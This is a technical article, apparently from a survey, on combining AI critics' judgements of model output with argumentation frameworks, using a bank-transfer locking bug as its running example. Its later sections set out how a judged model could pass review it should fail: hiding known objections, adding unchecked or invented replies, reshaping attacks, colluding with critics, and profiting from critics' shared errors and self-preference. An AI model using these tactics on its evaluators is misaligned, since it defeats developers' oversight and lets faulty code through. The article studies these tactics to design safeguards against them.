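- "Out" wins for an argument exactly when "in" wins for at least one of its attackers.
- "In" wins for an argument exactly when neither "in" nor "undecided" wins for any of its attackers.

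The last two largely apply the labelling rules to the outcome of the vote. A developer can check them afterwards but can't ensure them by choosing careful critics, because the combined labelling can fail to be legitimate even when every critic's labelling is.

Caminada and Pigozzi avoid illegitimate results with a cautious procedure. It first accepts an argument if every agent accepts it, rejects it if every agent rejects it, and otherwise leaves it undecided. It then withdraws any acceptance or rejection that the remaining labels don't justify, and repeats this until nothing changes. In the example, the first stage rejects O and leaves D₁ and D₂ undecided. The second stage withdraws the rejection because neither objection is accepted, so all three arguments end up undecided.

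The procedure ignores how many agents hold each view. If 99 critics accepted D₁ and one accepted D₂, the result would be the same. Caminada and Pigozzi want no member to have to defend a group decision that conflicts with their own beliefs. That makes sense for a court or a cabinet, but an AI critic doesn't have to defend the developer's decision. The procedure is still useful for finding conclusions that every critic accepts and that the group's shared labels can justify.

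### Copying one critic

In *Breaking the Cycle*, Müller, Istenič Urh and colleagues consider agents who agree on the attacks but disagree about which arguments are stronger. Each agent ranks the arguments in cycles, and a voting rule combines the rankings. Within each cycle, the method then removes attacks by lower-ranked arguments on higher-ranked ones, which leaves no cycles in the graph.

Standard voting rules can overturn unanimous verdicts here too. Suppose three replies, R₁, R₂ and R₃, each attack an objection A, which is the only attacker of O. A further argument, Y, and each reply attack each other. Each critic ranks a different reply first and Y second. Each critic's top reply therefore defeats Y and A, so every critic accepts O. But two of the three critics rank Y above each reply, so the combined ranking puts Y first. Y then defeats all three replies, so A is accepted and O is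 rejected.

Müller and colleagues prove that this problem affects every rule that ranks an argument first whenever it beats each of the others head to head. The proof applies when there are at least three agents and at least four arguments in cycles, except when there are exactly four agents and four such arguments. For some numbers of agents, rules that award points for each position in a ranking also fail when four or more arguments are in cycles.

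Representative-agent rules avoid the problem by copying one agent's whole ranking. They can't overturn a unanimous verdict, because the chosen agent shares it. One such rule copies the most common ranking, and another copies a ranking closest to the others on average. A rule that copies the same agent every time also preserves unanimous verdicts, so this guarantee alone does not make a rule sensible.

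For AI critics, copying one ranking keeps the judgements consistent but discards the other critics' information. In the example with two servers, the unsafe function would pass under either critic's graph alone. Representative-agent rules are better suited to critics that all had the same evidence.

### Using votes to choose between extensions

A developer can also use the graph to limit the possible verdicts, then use the critics' votes to choose between them. Researchers use the term "collective opinion semantics" for methods that combine an attack graph with votes on its arguments.

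Suppose the graph is the version of the bank transfer in which B and C attack each other, so the preferred extensions are {B, O} and {C, A}. Three critics vote on each argument without having to be consistent:

| Critic | Accepts | Rejects |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | B, O | A, C |
| 2 | A, C | B, O |
| 3 | A, C, O | B |

A majority accepts A, C and O, although A attacks O. One collective opinion semantics instead scores each extension by adding a point for each vote that matches it and subtracting a point for each vote that does not. {C, A} scores −4 + 4 + 2 = 2, and {B, O} scores −2, so the developer accepts C and A and rejects the function.

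In *Truth-Tracking Evaluation in Opinion-Based Argumentation*, Rossie, Delobelle and colleagues (2026) tested such methods on 726 randomly generated graphs with 5 to 40 arguments. Every graph had at least two preferred extensions, and the researchers picked one at random as the truth. They simulated groups of 100 voters whose votes matched the truth at a chosen average rate. A method succeeded fully only if it returned exactly the true extension.

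When 60% of votes were correct on average, the scoring method succeeded more than 95% of the time under preferred semantics. A majority vote on each argument succeeded much less often, but Rossie and colleagues report its success rate as both 25% and about 70% for what appears to be the same setting. With only five voters, the scoring method succeeded 50% of the time according to one passage and 60% according to another, and the majority vote almost never succeeded.

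Another successful method removed an attack if the attacker had less support than its target, then computed the extensions. It nearly matched the scoring method under preferred semantics but did much worse under complete semantics, where one extension can contain another. A method based on Caminada and Pigozzi's work did poorly at almost every level of reliability, because it could resolve a disagreement only if the votes were unanimous.

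The test favours methods that use the graph, because they choose from a short list that always contains the truth, whereas a majority vote has to get every argument right separately. If five independent voters are each right about an argument 60% of the time, their majority is right about it 68% of the time, but it is right about all ten of ten such arguments only 2% of the time. A developer who mainly needs to know whether O is true would care less about this difference.

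The simulated voters also had a correct graph and made random mistakes, whereas AI critics may share mistakes, and their graph may contain false attacks or lack real ones. If the graph is wrong, the true position may not be among its extensions, in which case no number of votes can select it. The majority graph of the three logs has only one extension, the empty set, so voting would make no difference.

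### Choosing a method for AI critics

Pooling is the best starting point when critics have seen different evidence, because any vote can discard a fact that only one critic could find. But pooling also lets one careless critic add false attacks. A developer can reduce this risk by pooling the arguments and then showing each disputed attack, with its evidence, to all the critics before they vote on it. Critics who still can't judge it should abstain, and the quota should apply only to those who vote.

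Critics with different roles create a similar problem. The five skeptics in *Tree-of-Concerns* each look for one kind of fault, so a flaw in a proof might get only one vote out of five. The developer could let each specialist decide the attacks in its own field, but Chen and Endriss cite a result that such expert rights can conflict with basic efficiency requirements if the combined graph must always have a stable extension. For example, three specialists who each decided one of the attacks between the logs could create the three-way cycle without any of them reporting a cycle. This matters less if the developer uses grounded or preferred semantics, since neither requires a stable extension.

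A critic's role also affects how much weight its vote deserves. A critic told to find faults will report attacks on an output more readily than a neutral critic would, so three such critics reporting the same attack are weaker evidence than three neutral ones.

When critics differ in reliability, treating them equally can make the result worse. Suppose one critic judges attacks correctly 90% of the time and four others do so 60% of the time, with independent errors. A majority of the five is right 79% of the time, so the developer would do better to follow the best critic alone. The optimal weighted vote would always side with that critic, because the other four have less weight combined. The developer needs test cases with known answers to estimate these rates. A critic that is good at finding bugs may not be equally good at judging whether a reply answers an objection.

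Voting on the critics' verdicts takes the least work, since the critics don't need a shared list of arguments. It is also the method most prone to wrong results, because it discards the critics' reasons. It can still serve as a check on the pooled graph. In the example with two servers, both critics pass the function, but it fails under the pooled graph. That difference depends on argument T, so the developer should find out whether the service runs on two servers.

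## Arguments supplied by the judged model

In the bank transfer example, outside critics supplied every argument except the claim itself. Developers often include replies defending the output as well. *Tree-of-Concerns* has an advocate reply on the paper's behalf, and a developer could send the critics' objections back to the model that wrote the function. That model may know things about its code that the critics missed, so its answers can be valuable, but they can also be wrong, and Dung's rules treat them like any other argument.

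### An unchecked reply

In the chain C → B → A → O, O fails because nothing attacks C, Critic 3's argument that the calling code releases the lock before the write. Suppose the judged model now replies:

M: the line that Critic 3 cites is in another function

M attacks C, and nothing attacks M. The grounded algorithm labels M in, C out, B in, A out and O in, so the function passes. The labels would be the same if M were false, because the algorithm accepts every unattacked argument.

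Critic 3 may insist that the line is in the calling code. C and M then contradict each other, and if neither is stronger, C also attacks M. Every argument now has an attacker, so the grounded semantics leaves all five undecided. Both graphs describe the same code and differ only in whether the labeller drew an arrow from C to M. Some systems would never include that arrow. Cunningham and colleagues let speakers attack only earlier speakers, and ArgRE lets a refinement defeat the critique it resolves.

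If arguments can attack only earlier ones, the last speaker wins. If Critic 3 adds a new argument, N, that the cited line is in the calling code after all, N defeats M and O is no longer accepted. Another reply from the model would restore O. The table shows what happens to O under different procedures, assuming the other arguments are sound.

| Procedure | If M is true | If M is false |
|---|---|---|
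| The discussion ends before M | Rejected | Rejected |
| M comes last and nobody checks it | Accepted | Accepted |
| M and C attack each other and nobody checks either | Undecided | Undecided |
| N comes last and nobody checks it | Rejected | Rejected |
| Someone opens the file and checks M | Accepted | Rejected |

Only the check makes the verdict depend on whether M is true.

If the model can nearly always produce a reply, a pass without a check is weak evidence of safety. Suppose half of all functions like this one are safe, and a function passes if the model's reply stands. If the model produces a plausible reply for 95% of safe functions and 80% of unsafe ones, a function that passes has a 54% chance of being safe. If a check then removes 90% of the false replies and 10% of the true ones, that chance rises to 91%.

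Speaking first may be an advantage among language models, even though the last speaker has the advantage in an argumentation graph. Xu, Hooi and Qiao (2026) found in *When Order Matters* that when models debate in sequence, the first speaker has a disproportionate influence on the final answer. Speaking after weaker models offset much of a stronger model's reasoning advantage. The judged model in effect speaks first, because the critics start from its output. If it also replies last, it may influence the critics through its output and the solver through its reply.

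A reply can also remove an objection by persuading the critic to withdraw it. *Challenging the Evaluator* (2025) tests the prediction that models more readily accept a counterargument when it is framed as conversational feedback than when they judge it side by side with their own answer. A developer can guard against this by keeping withdrawn objections in the graph and asking a model outside the exchange to compare each one with the reply.

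### Adding arguments to change a verdict

*Expanding Argumentation Frameworks* (Baumann and Brewka, 2010) studies when adding new arguments can get a chosen set of arguments accepted, a problem called enforcement. *Enforcement in Formal Argumentation* (Baumann, Doutre and colleagues, 2021) surveys the results and extends them to more semantics. Under the grounded, preferred, complete and stable semantics, a single new argument can always make any conflict-free set part of an extension. The new argument attacks every unwanted argument, and no existing argument attacks it.

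One new attack, on either A or C, is enough to enforce O in the original chain, though the judged model could also add an argument that attacks A, B and C. Baumann and colleagues measure the effort of enforcement by the number of attacks added or removed, and one of their examples shows that an indirect route can take fewer changes. Arguments b and c both attack a, d attacks both b and c, and e attacks d. Defeating b and c separately takes two new attacks, but defeating e takes only one and lets d defeat them both. A judged model could similarly overcome two objections by disputing a remark about an earlier reply, without mentioning either objection. M is also indirect. It concerns the location of a line, so someone who reads only the direct replies to Critic 1's objection would miss it.

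Enforcement by adding arguments can't get O and A accepted together, because A attacks O. If O belongs to no admissible set in the original graph, and the additions create no new attacks between existing arguments, then every admissible set that contains O in the new graph must also contain a new argument. A set made up only of old arguments would face the same old attackers and have the same defences as before, so it would already have been admissible. In the bank transfer, O can't be accepted again without M or a similar new argument.

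The judged model could avoid leaving that trace by changing the attacks between existing arguments. If it convinces the labeller that Critic 2's argument also answers Critic 3's, the graph gains the attack B → C but no new argument, and O goes from rejected to undecided under the grounded semantics. A developer should therefore record who proposed each attack as well as who made each argument.

A stricter rule would forbid the judged model's arguments from attacking anyone else's. Under the grounded and preferred semantics, adding the model's arguments would then not change the status of the critics' arguments or of O. The model could explain its work but could not rebut a critic, even a mistaken one. The rule doesn't work for stable semantics, because an added argument that attacks itself can leave the graph with no stable extension, in which case O passes by default.

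These theorems may overstate what a reply can do to a well-supported objection. Prakken and de Winter warn that work on changing abstract graphs often assumes that every argument can be attacked, which is not always true. If a program has confirmed which function contains the cited line, the developer can enter that fact as an axiom in ASPIC+, and a reply denying it then has no effect.

### Objections that never enter the graph

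If the judged model also writes the critiques, it can get its output accepted without saying anything false. A graph that contains only O has the grounded extension {O}. O is also accepted if the model raises ten trivial objections and answers each of them well. That graph has 21 arguments and looks like a thorough review, but O is accepted by default if nobody mentions that two requests can overlap.

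The omission may be accidental. *Self-Correction Bench* (2025) found that models often fail to correct errors in their own output that they would correct if the errors appeared to come from outside. The measured blind spot averaged 64.5% across models and was 41.4% for Claude Sonnet 4, though newer models may do better. Adding the word "Wait" after the faulty output prompted models to correct themselves, which suggests that they could recognise many of the errors but did not go back to look for them.

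Models can also strategically omit information. *From Hallucination to Scheming* (2026), a review of research on deception by language models, cites a study called WOLF in which agents withheld information relevant to their roles to avoid detection.

Takahashi and Yokohama, in *On a Formal Treatment of Deception in Argumentative Dialogues*, define deception as giving an argument while hiding another that attacks it. They take this from a classification by Caminada, who distinguishes it from lying and from making claims without knowing whether they are true. In their example, Alice wants Bob to join Professor Charlie's laboratory. She truthfully tells him that Charlie is generous but doesn't mention that Charlie is strict, although she knows that Bob dislikes strict professors.

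A listener can challenge a speaker only if the listener knows, or can guess, what the speaker knows. Takahashi and Yokohama therefore give each participant a second graph, which predicts the other's arguments. An argument is suspicious if, according to the listener's prediction, the speaker should not accept it, and the speaker then has to offer an excuse. Honest arguments can look suspicious, and dishonest ones can escape suspicion if the prediction is incomplete.

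Logs of the files an AI model opened and the tests it ran give a developer some evidence of what the model knows. If the log shows that the model read a line of code that releases a lock, the developer has reason to ask why the model didn't mention it. However, the log can't show whether the model understood the line.

### When revealing everything is the best policy

In *A Characterisation of Strategy-Proofness for Grounded Argumentation Semantics*, Rahwan, Larson and Tohmé study speakers who each want one particular argument accepted. Each speaker chooses which arguments to reveal, and a program computes the grounded extension of the revealed arguments.

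Their first example has the same structure as the bank transfer. One speaker knows C and O and wants O accepted, a second knows B, and a third knows A. If all three reveal everything they know, O fails. If the first speaker hides C, B defeats A and O is accepted. So a judged model that has noticed that the lock is released early gets a better verdict by not mentioning it.

Rahwan and colleagues prove that every speaker does best by revealing all their arguments, whatever the others do, if no speaker has an argument that directly or indirectly defeats the one that speaker wants accepted. An argument indirectly defeats another if a path with an odd number of attacks leads from the first to the second. The path C → B → A → O has three attacks, so the guarantee does not cover a model that has argument C.

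Honesty can still be the model's best strategy without that guarantee. Suppose the model also knows that the database rejects any write based on an outdated balance, and nobody can dispute this. O is then accepted even with C in the graph, so the model gains nothing by hiding C.

The theorem assumes that an outside verifier can tell whether a speaker has any plausible basis for an argument, and that speakers caught inventing arguments are excluded. When speakers can also invent arguments, Rahwan and colleagues' guarantee further requires that no speaker can invent an argument that directly or indirectly defends the one it wants accepted. If the model invented M, this condition fails, because M → C → B → A → O has four attacks, and an even number makes M an indirect defender of O. A language model can write a reply to almost any objection, so the condition will rarely hold.

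In *Dishonest Arguments in Debate Games* (2012), Sakama considers players who use false or inaccurate arguments to win. A courtroom example in Sakama's *Debate Games in Logic Programming* (2013) shows how a false reply can succeed. A prosecutor relies on a witness who saw the suspect at night, and the defence objects that it was too dark to see. The prosecutor answers that there was a light at the victim's apartment, knowing that it was broken. The defence doesn't know this and has no answer.

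In Sakama's model, players have a reason to be dishonest only when they have no honest reply. An honest player who knows everything the opponent knows, and more, always wins. This is a reason to give critics all the files, instructions and test results that the judged model had. Real critics can still overlook information they were given, which Sakama's model doesn't account for.

The theory assumes speakers want a particular result. A judged model may have no such aim, but a mistaken model affects the graph in the same way as a dishonest one.

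### Why computational difficulty is weak protection

*Strategic Argumentation* (Governatori, Maher and Olivieri, 2021) treats hiding arguments as a normal part of adversarial debate and notes that honesty is the best policy only in very restrictive circumstances. In the games it describes, two players take turns adding arguments from their private sets. Each move must change the result in the player's favour, and a player who has no such move loses.

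They are more concerned with corruption, which includes spying on an opponent and colluding to fix the result. Maher (2016), in *Resistance to Corruption of Strategic Argumentation*, compares the difficulty of exploiting corruption with that of playing honestly. Under the grounded semantics, the results are:

| Task | Worst-case complexity |
|---|---|
| Decide whether a player has an effective move | NP-complete |
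| Decide whether colluding players can arrange a chosen result | Σ₂ᵖ-complete |
| Decide whether a player who knows the opponent's arguments can force a win | PSPACE-complete |

Computer scientists believe each task is harder than the one above it. Maher calls a game resistant to corruption if exploiting the corruption is harder than playing honestly, so the grounded semantics counts as resistant.

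This difficulty gives a developer little protection, because disputes over AI output are usually small. A model with ten prepared arguments has only 1,024 possible selections, and a program can try them all almost instantly. Maher's players also choose from a fixed stock, whereas a language model can write new arguments. By Baumann and Brewka's result, one well-aimed argument is enough, and C is easy to identify as the target. The model also doesn't need a plan that is certain to work. If unchecked replies get one faulty function in ten accepted by luck, some of those functions will lose money.

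Collusion is a particular concern when the judged model or a copy of it supplies the critiques. Governatori and colleagues consider audit rules, such as requiring players to move if they can and to add no unnecessary arguments. But they describe a game in which one player's choice between two arguments determines who wins. A rule that banned either choice would sometimes stop an honest player from winning, so no set of fair rules can expose every case of collusion. Similarly, a critic limited to one objection could pick an objection the judged model can answer instead of one it can't, and this would look like an ordinary error of judgement. Governatori and colleagues also rely on computational difficulty to deter collusion.

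### Safeguards and their costs

Labeling each argument with its author takes almost no effort and shows which of the judged model's arguments to check first. Under the grounded semantics, an added argument can turn O from rejected or undecided to accepted only if a path with an even number of attacks leads from that argument to O, as one does from M.

Labels that name an argument's source can mislead when arguments share material. If Critic 2 repeats the model's explanation, the record will name Critic 2 as the source. Wallner warns that operations on an abstract graph can miss dependencies between arguments that the graph leaves out. The developer can reduce this problem by recording a source for every premise, as the structure of ASPIC+ allows. Software should create these records because a model might conceal a claim's source. *From Hallucination to Scheming* found no benchmark that explicitly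 tests for such concealment.

The developer can compute the verdict twice, once with every argument and once with all of the judged model's arguments except O removed.

| With the model's arguments | Without them | What this indicates |
|---|---|---|
| O accepted | O accepted | O does not need the model's replies |
| O accepted | O rejected or undecided | O passes only because of the model's replies |
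| O rejected | O accepted | The model's own statements defeat its output |
| O rejected | O rejected | The critics' objections are enough to defeat O |

With M in the graph, the bank transfer falls in the second row. If M is true, relying only on the calculation without M would reject a safe function. It would also discard the judged model's admissions of faults. If the model itself had reported that the lock was released early, removing its arguments would delete C, and O would pass. For high-stakes code, a cautious developer can require O to pass both calculations and check the model's replies if O passes only when they are included.

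Excluding all of the model's arguments would also hide any contradictions between them. In an example from Governatori and colleagues, investigators find a murder suspect's ID card near the scene, and he says someone stole it. Later he claims to have been at a facility that admits nobody without a card. This contradicts his story about the theft, and the contradiction would not have emerged if he had been stopped from making further statements.

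Removing the judged model's arguments can't reveal missing objections, because it only deletes arguments that someone made. If the judged model wrote every critique, removal leaves only O, which the grounded semantics accepts. Both calculations then agree, so the result falls in the reassuring first row even though no independent critic has examined the function. A developer should trust that row only if outside critics have reviewed the output.

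The developer can require independent evidence, so that M cannot attack C until a source other than the judged model confirms M. In this case, a program could look up the cited line. This safeguard is the best at separating true replies from false ones, but each check takes time, and some true replies are hard to confirm. A model might correctly say that the service never receives two requests at once, but the evidence could be in another company's system. The requirement should also cover undercutting replies, because in ASPIC+ even a weak undercutter succeeds. A test written by the judged model does not count as independent until someone has checked that it would fail on faulty code.

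**Assigning a burden of proof.** Governatori and colleagues distinguish two kinds of game. In one, the proponent has to establish a claim and the opponent has to establish its contrary. In the other, the opponent only has to prevent the claim from being accepted. The difference matters when M and C attack each other and O is undecided. The developer then holds the function back if the judged model has the burden of proof, but passes it if the critics have to establish a fault.

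A stricter version applies the burden to each reply, so that M defeats C only if M is stronger. If they are equally strong, only C's attack succeeds, and O is rejected instead of undecided. In either version, one mistaken critic can block a correct output. That may be acceptable for code that moves money, but probably not for a draft email.

Letting outside critics reply last stops the judged model from winning with a final claim that nobody has had a chance to answer. But it gives critics the same advantage, so a critic's false reply N would defeat the model's true claim M. If contradictory claims attack each other whatever their order, a last-minute objection can cause a deadlock but can't win outright. The extra round also takes more computation, and it helps only if some critic can tell that M is false.

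A developer can test these safeguards by planting a dishonest participant. *Counting Moves, Weighing Voices* (2026) does this with a council of language models. One member is told to argue against the correct answer while behaving like an ordinary member, to challenge every argument for that answer, and to concede to arguments for any other. For code review, one model could defend functions with known bugs while another defends correct functions. The developer would then count how many false and true replies each safeguard stops.

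Finding missing objections requires a separate review. *When Does a Second Model Help?* (2026) examines defects that one reviewing model misses and another catches. It uses Jaccard overlap, the number of defects that both find divided by the number that either finds. Similar counts can give a rough estimate of how many defects both reviewers missed. Suppose one reviewer finds 12 real defects across a set of programs and another finds 10, including 6 that the first also found. The overlap is 6 out of 16, or 0.375. If the reviewers find defects independently and every defect is equally easy to find, the programs contain about 12 × 10 / 6 = 20 defects, so both reviewers missed about four. If they tend to miss the same defects, as two versions of one model might, the true number is higher.

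## Critics that share the judged model's errors and preferences

Critics can also miss a fault that no one is hiding. If the judged model mistakenly treats the balance as protected by a lock, critics trained on similar data may make the same error. A panel of nine critics can then provide far fewer than nine independent opinions.

### Counting independent votes

A critic gets a score of 1 for each output it judges wrongly and 0 for each it judges correctly. The error correlation r between two critics is the correlation between their scores across many outputs. It is 0 if knowing which outputs one critic misjudges doesn't help predict which the other will, and 1 if both misjudge exactly the same outputs.

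Suppose n critics have equal error rates and every pair has the same correlation r. If one critic's score has variance σ², the average of all n scores has variance σ²(1 + (n − 1)r)/n. The average of m independent scores has variance σ²/m. Setting the two equal gives the panel's effective number of independent votes:

m = n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

For nine critics with r = 0.5, m = 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.5) = 1.8. Further critics add very little, because m cannot exceed 1/r, which is 2 here. If correlations differ between pairs, their average can replace r, but the formula still assumes equal error rates.

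Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured these correlations for nine models from seven developers. In the main test, each model read 1,000 pairs of sentences and decided whether the first implied the second, contradicted it or did neither. The majority view of 100 human annotators counted as correct. The average correlation was 0.391, so the nine models amounted to 2.18 independent votes. Their majority vote was right on 72.0% of the pairs, barely more often than the best single model (71.8%). In a simulation, independent models with the same individual error patterns reached about 94%.

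All nine models were wrong on 51 pairs. If their errors had been independent, the expected number would have been less than one. They all chose the same wrong label on 29 of those pairs and split between the two wrong labels on the other 22.

Ambiguous sentences explain some of the correlation. Kohli estimates that even ten human annotators count as only 4.0 to 5.8 independent votes on such questions. But when Kohli shuffled each model's errors among sentence pairs that people found similarly contentious, the average correlation fell to 0.060, so most of the original correlation came from something else that the models share.

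Li, Yu and Li (2026), in *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?*, tested 32 models on questions from the same three datasets that Kohli used. When answers were scored as right or wrong, the 32 models were worth between 1.97 and 2.23 votes, no more than Kohli's nine models were. The panel matched the spread of human answers as well as 2.3 to 3.8 randomly chosen people did, and its departures from that spread were about as varied as those of 4.2 to 6.5 people.

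The results differ because right-or-wrong scoring discards information. If 60% of people choose one label, 30% a second and 10% a third, a model that chooses the second label and a model that chooses the third are both marked wrong, and the score doesn't record which mistake each made. A developer who needs only a pass or a fail should use the lower count. Someone collecting a range of objections may care more about variety, although Li and colleagues prove that a panel's answers can become more varied while their average moves further from the human average.

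Another measure of shared errors is how often two models give the same wrong answer when both are wrong. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, measured this for 71 models on 14,042 multiple-choice questions with three wrong options each. When both models in a pair were wrong, they agreed 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked wrong options at random. Some wrong options are more tempting than others, so people would probably agree more than 33% of the time too. More worryingly, accurate models agreed on their errors more often than inaccurate ones, even when they came from different companies. The mistakes that accurate models still make may therefore be harder for other accurate models to catch.

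### Missing attackers and unanswered false attacks

When every critic overlooks the same fault, the graph contains no attack based on it. Suppose no critic notices that the calling code releases the lock before the write. The graph is then B → A → O, and every semantics accepts the claim that the function is safe.

A shared misconception has the opposite effect. Suppose every critic wrongly believes that the lock is released whenever one function calls another. One of them will attack the lock on this ground, and the others won't reply because they agree. The graph becomes C → B → A → O, and every semantics rejects a safe function. If the developer raises C's strength each time a critic repeats it, the mistake will also look well supported.

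Miyaguchi and Johnston (2026), in *DS@GT ARC at Touché*, describe a real case of a missing attacker. A debating system had to argue against a user who said that the Earth is not flat, but it agreed with the user. Human annotators failed the response on all four criteria for this reason, while six language models from three developers passed it on all four. The models' shared prompt called the response a "counter-argument", which may have led them all to assume that it was one. Critics can therefore share an error because of their instructions as well as their training.

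No semantics can correct an error that every critic shares, because a semantics uses only the arguments and attacks in the graph. If the critics write the same comments about a safe function and a function with a fault they all miss, the two graphs are identical. Any semantics then gives both functions the same verdict, which is wrong for one of them. A more cautious semantics could reject the faulty function only by rejecting the safe one too.

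The effective number of votes doesn't reveal how often every critic misses a fault. Suppose two panels each have three critics. In both panels, each critic misses 20% of faults and each pair jointly misses 10%, so r is 0.375 and the effective number is 1.71. The panels could still differ like this:

| Critics who miss the fault | Share of faults, first panel | Share of faults, second panel |
|---|---|---|
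| None | 70% | 60% |
| Exactly one | 0% | 30% |
| Exactly two | 30% | 0% |
| All three | 0% | 10% |

In the first panel, at least one critic finds each fault, so pooling the critics' objections puts an attack on every fault into the graph. In the second, all the critics miss the same tenth of the faults, so the graph contains no attacks based on them. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (2026) proves that pairwise correlations do not determine how often all models fail together. It also shows that a method that selects one model's answer cannot be right when every model is wrong, which limits any such method to 94.9% accuracy with Kohli's nine models.

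A pooled graph can sometimes overcome this limit by combining what different critics identified, as in the earlier example with two servers, but it can't add a fact that none of them identified.

### Repeated objections in peer review

*Twice-Told Critiques* compared reviews of the same paper and gives evidence on whether reviewers are becoming less distinct as AI use spreads. It measures overlap as the number of problems that two reviews share, divided by the number in the review that lists fewer. It found that average overlap rose from 12.0% at the 2026 ICLR conference to 21.3% at the 2027 one. Reviews did not get shorter, but a third review added 5.46 new problems to the first two, down from 6.12.

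AI use probably explains part of this rise. Overlap between reviews that a detector did not flag as machine-written rose from 10.8% to 14.5%, an increase of 3.7 percentage points, compared with 9.3 points across all pairs. The 5.6-point difference is associated with flagged reviews. Similar wording doesn't seem to be the main cause, since having a model rewrite human reviews from an outline of their points raised measured overlap by only 0.9 points. But the detector also flagged 39.5% of human reviews that a model had only polished, and some reviewers may have used AI in ways it did not detect.

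Reviews written entirely by AI overlap more clearly. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) compared reviews of papers from Nature-family journals, counting two criticisms as a match only when they had the same target and substance. Pairs of AI reviewers shared 20.9% of their criticisms, compared with 3.4% for pairs of human reviewers. *Stop Automating Peer Review Without Rigorous Evaluation* (2026) likewise found less variety of perspective among AI reviewers of ICLR papers.

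Two good reviewers may both report an obvious flaw, so repetition does not by itself show that they share errors. These studies show that each additional AI review contributes less, but they do not measure how many flaws all the reviewers missed. If four critics raise the same objection, a developer might conclude that the critics examined the output thoroughly when they only examined the same part of it.

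### Leniency toward one's own work

A model may also judge its own output, or a closely related model's, more leniently than other work, which researchers call self-preference. This bias is hard to measure because a good model's output often merits the high scores the model gives it.

Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026), in *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, avoided this problem by using criteria that a program can check, such as whether code passes a particular test. Twelve models produced answers and then judged all the answers, one criterion at a time. For criteria that an answer had failed, the researchers compared how often a model wrongly passed its own answers with how often it wrongly passed answers by unrelated models.

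On coding problems, most models were more lenient toward themselves. Claude Sonnet 4.5 passed its own failures at 1.78 times the rate it passed other models' failures, and for GPT-5 the ratio was 20.15. GPT-5's ratio is probably so large because it rarely passed other models' failures. Since 97% of its verdicts were correct, even 20 times that rate may not produce many false passes. On a simpler instruction-following test, only two of the twelve models showed a statistically significant effect.

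Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, tested whether earlier studies had mistaken models' poor judgement for bias towards their own answers. A model that can't solve a problem may also struggle to recognise a correct solution, whoever wrote it. The researchers therefore took questions that a model had answered incorrectly and asked it to choose between its own answer and a better one. They then repeated the comparison, replacing the model's answer with another model's wrong answer to the same question.

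Across 37,448 comparisons based on four earlier studies, this control accounted for 89.6% of the apparent self-preference. The rest was unevenly spread. On one set of general-knowledge questions, Llama 3.3 70B still favoured its own wrong answers by 23.3 percentage points over other models' wrong answers. When judging news summaries, GPT-4 favoured its own by 22.8 points less.

### Labels that name the author

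Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, removed writing style from the comparison. Ten models each chose 20 story ingredients, such as events and character traits, from a fixed list of 200, and did this 30 times. The same models then scored all 300 selections from 1 to 7 without knowing which model had made each one. Seven of the ten gave their own selections higher average scores. After the researchers adjusted for selection quality and each judge's strictness, and excluded two judges that gave nearly everything the same scores, the difference was only 0.003 points.

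They then paired selections that a judge had scored almost equally and labelled each as "your own selection" or the work of "another language model", sometimes falsely. Selections labelled "own" scored 0.43 points higher than those labelled "another", while the true author made no significant difference. Compared with their earlier blind scores, six judges raised scores for work labelled as their own and lowered them for work labelled as another model's. Other judges' scores shifted in only one direction. In a follow-up with research proposals, the "own" label raised overall scores by about 0.2 points out of 10 but slightly lowered feasibility scores.

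These results appear to conflict with those of Pombal and colleagues, whose judges showed self-preference even though the prompts did not name the author. The tasks probably explain much of the difference. A model that misreads a coding problem when writing a program may misread it again when judging, and so pass a program that solves the wrong problem. A story selection has no correct answer, so this kind of mistake can't occur. The selections also lacked the wording that would help a model recognise its own code or prose.

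A shared mistake can look like favouritism even when a model judges another model's work. Kim and colleagues used one model's answers as the answer key for others. This overstated the accuracy of models weaker than that one, because their wrong answers counted as correct whenever the key contained the same mistake. Roytburg and colleagues' control removes some of this effect by comparing wrong answers to the same question. Pombal and colleagues instead compared each model's failures with other models' failures, which may have been on different tests, though they did group the coding results by difficulty. GPT-5's ratio stayed above 7 in three of the four groups, but another OpenAI model's fell from 5.97 overall to 1.13 in the hardest group. So part of the measured self-preference is probably repeated misunderstanding, and some may be real favouritism.

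Either cause changes which attacks enter the graph. A lenient critic may not report a failed test, so the objection never appears. If the same model labels the attacks, it may also accept its own weak reply to a sound objection, or overlook another critic's attack on that reply. The developer should therefore hide who made each argument from the model that labels the attacks. This takes almost no effort and removes the effect of explicit authorship labels, but it can't correct a misunderstanding that the author and the labeller share.

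### Selecting outputs that the critics approve

Shared errors become more harmful when a developer keeps generating outputs until one passes. Suppose 50% of a model's first drafts are safe, 45% have faults that the critics catch, and 5% have a fault that every critic misses. If the developer discards each rejected draft and tries again, 5 of every 55 drafts that pass are faulty, or about 9%. If the task is so hard that only 5% of drafts are safe, and 5% still have the missed fault, half of those that pass are faulty. This happens even if the model has no information about the critics.

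Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, analyse this problem for numerical scores. In a simple version of their model, each judge's score is the output's true quality plus an error common to all the judges and an error of the judge's own. The average score of J judges has an error variance of

(variance of the common error) + (variance of one judge's own error) / J

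If each judge's error combines a part that all the judges share and an independent part of its own, each with a variance of 0.5, averaging nine judges reduces the total variance from 1 to 0.556. Averaging 1.8 fully independent judges would have the same effect. No number of judges can bring the variance below 0.5, because averaging doesn't reduce the shared error. Disagreement between the judges depends only on their individual errors, so close agreement may mean that they are accurate or that they are all wrong together.

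Afrin and Shihab also prove that scores alone cannot distinguish these cases. If an output's true quality were higher and the judges' shared error lower by the same amount, every judge's score would be unchanged. Likewise, critiques alone cannot reveal an objection that no critic raised.

Shared error matters more when the highest-scoring output is selected. Under their assumptions about the errors, the expected overstatement of the winning output's quality is at most √(2v ln K), where v is the error variance of the average score and K is the number of candidates. With 32 candidates, this upper limit is 1.96 for the nine judges above and 0.88 for nine independent judges, measured in standard deviations of one judge's error.

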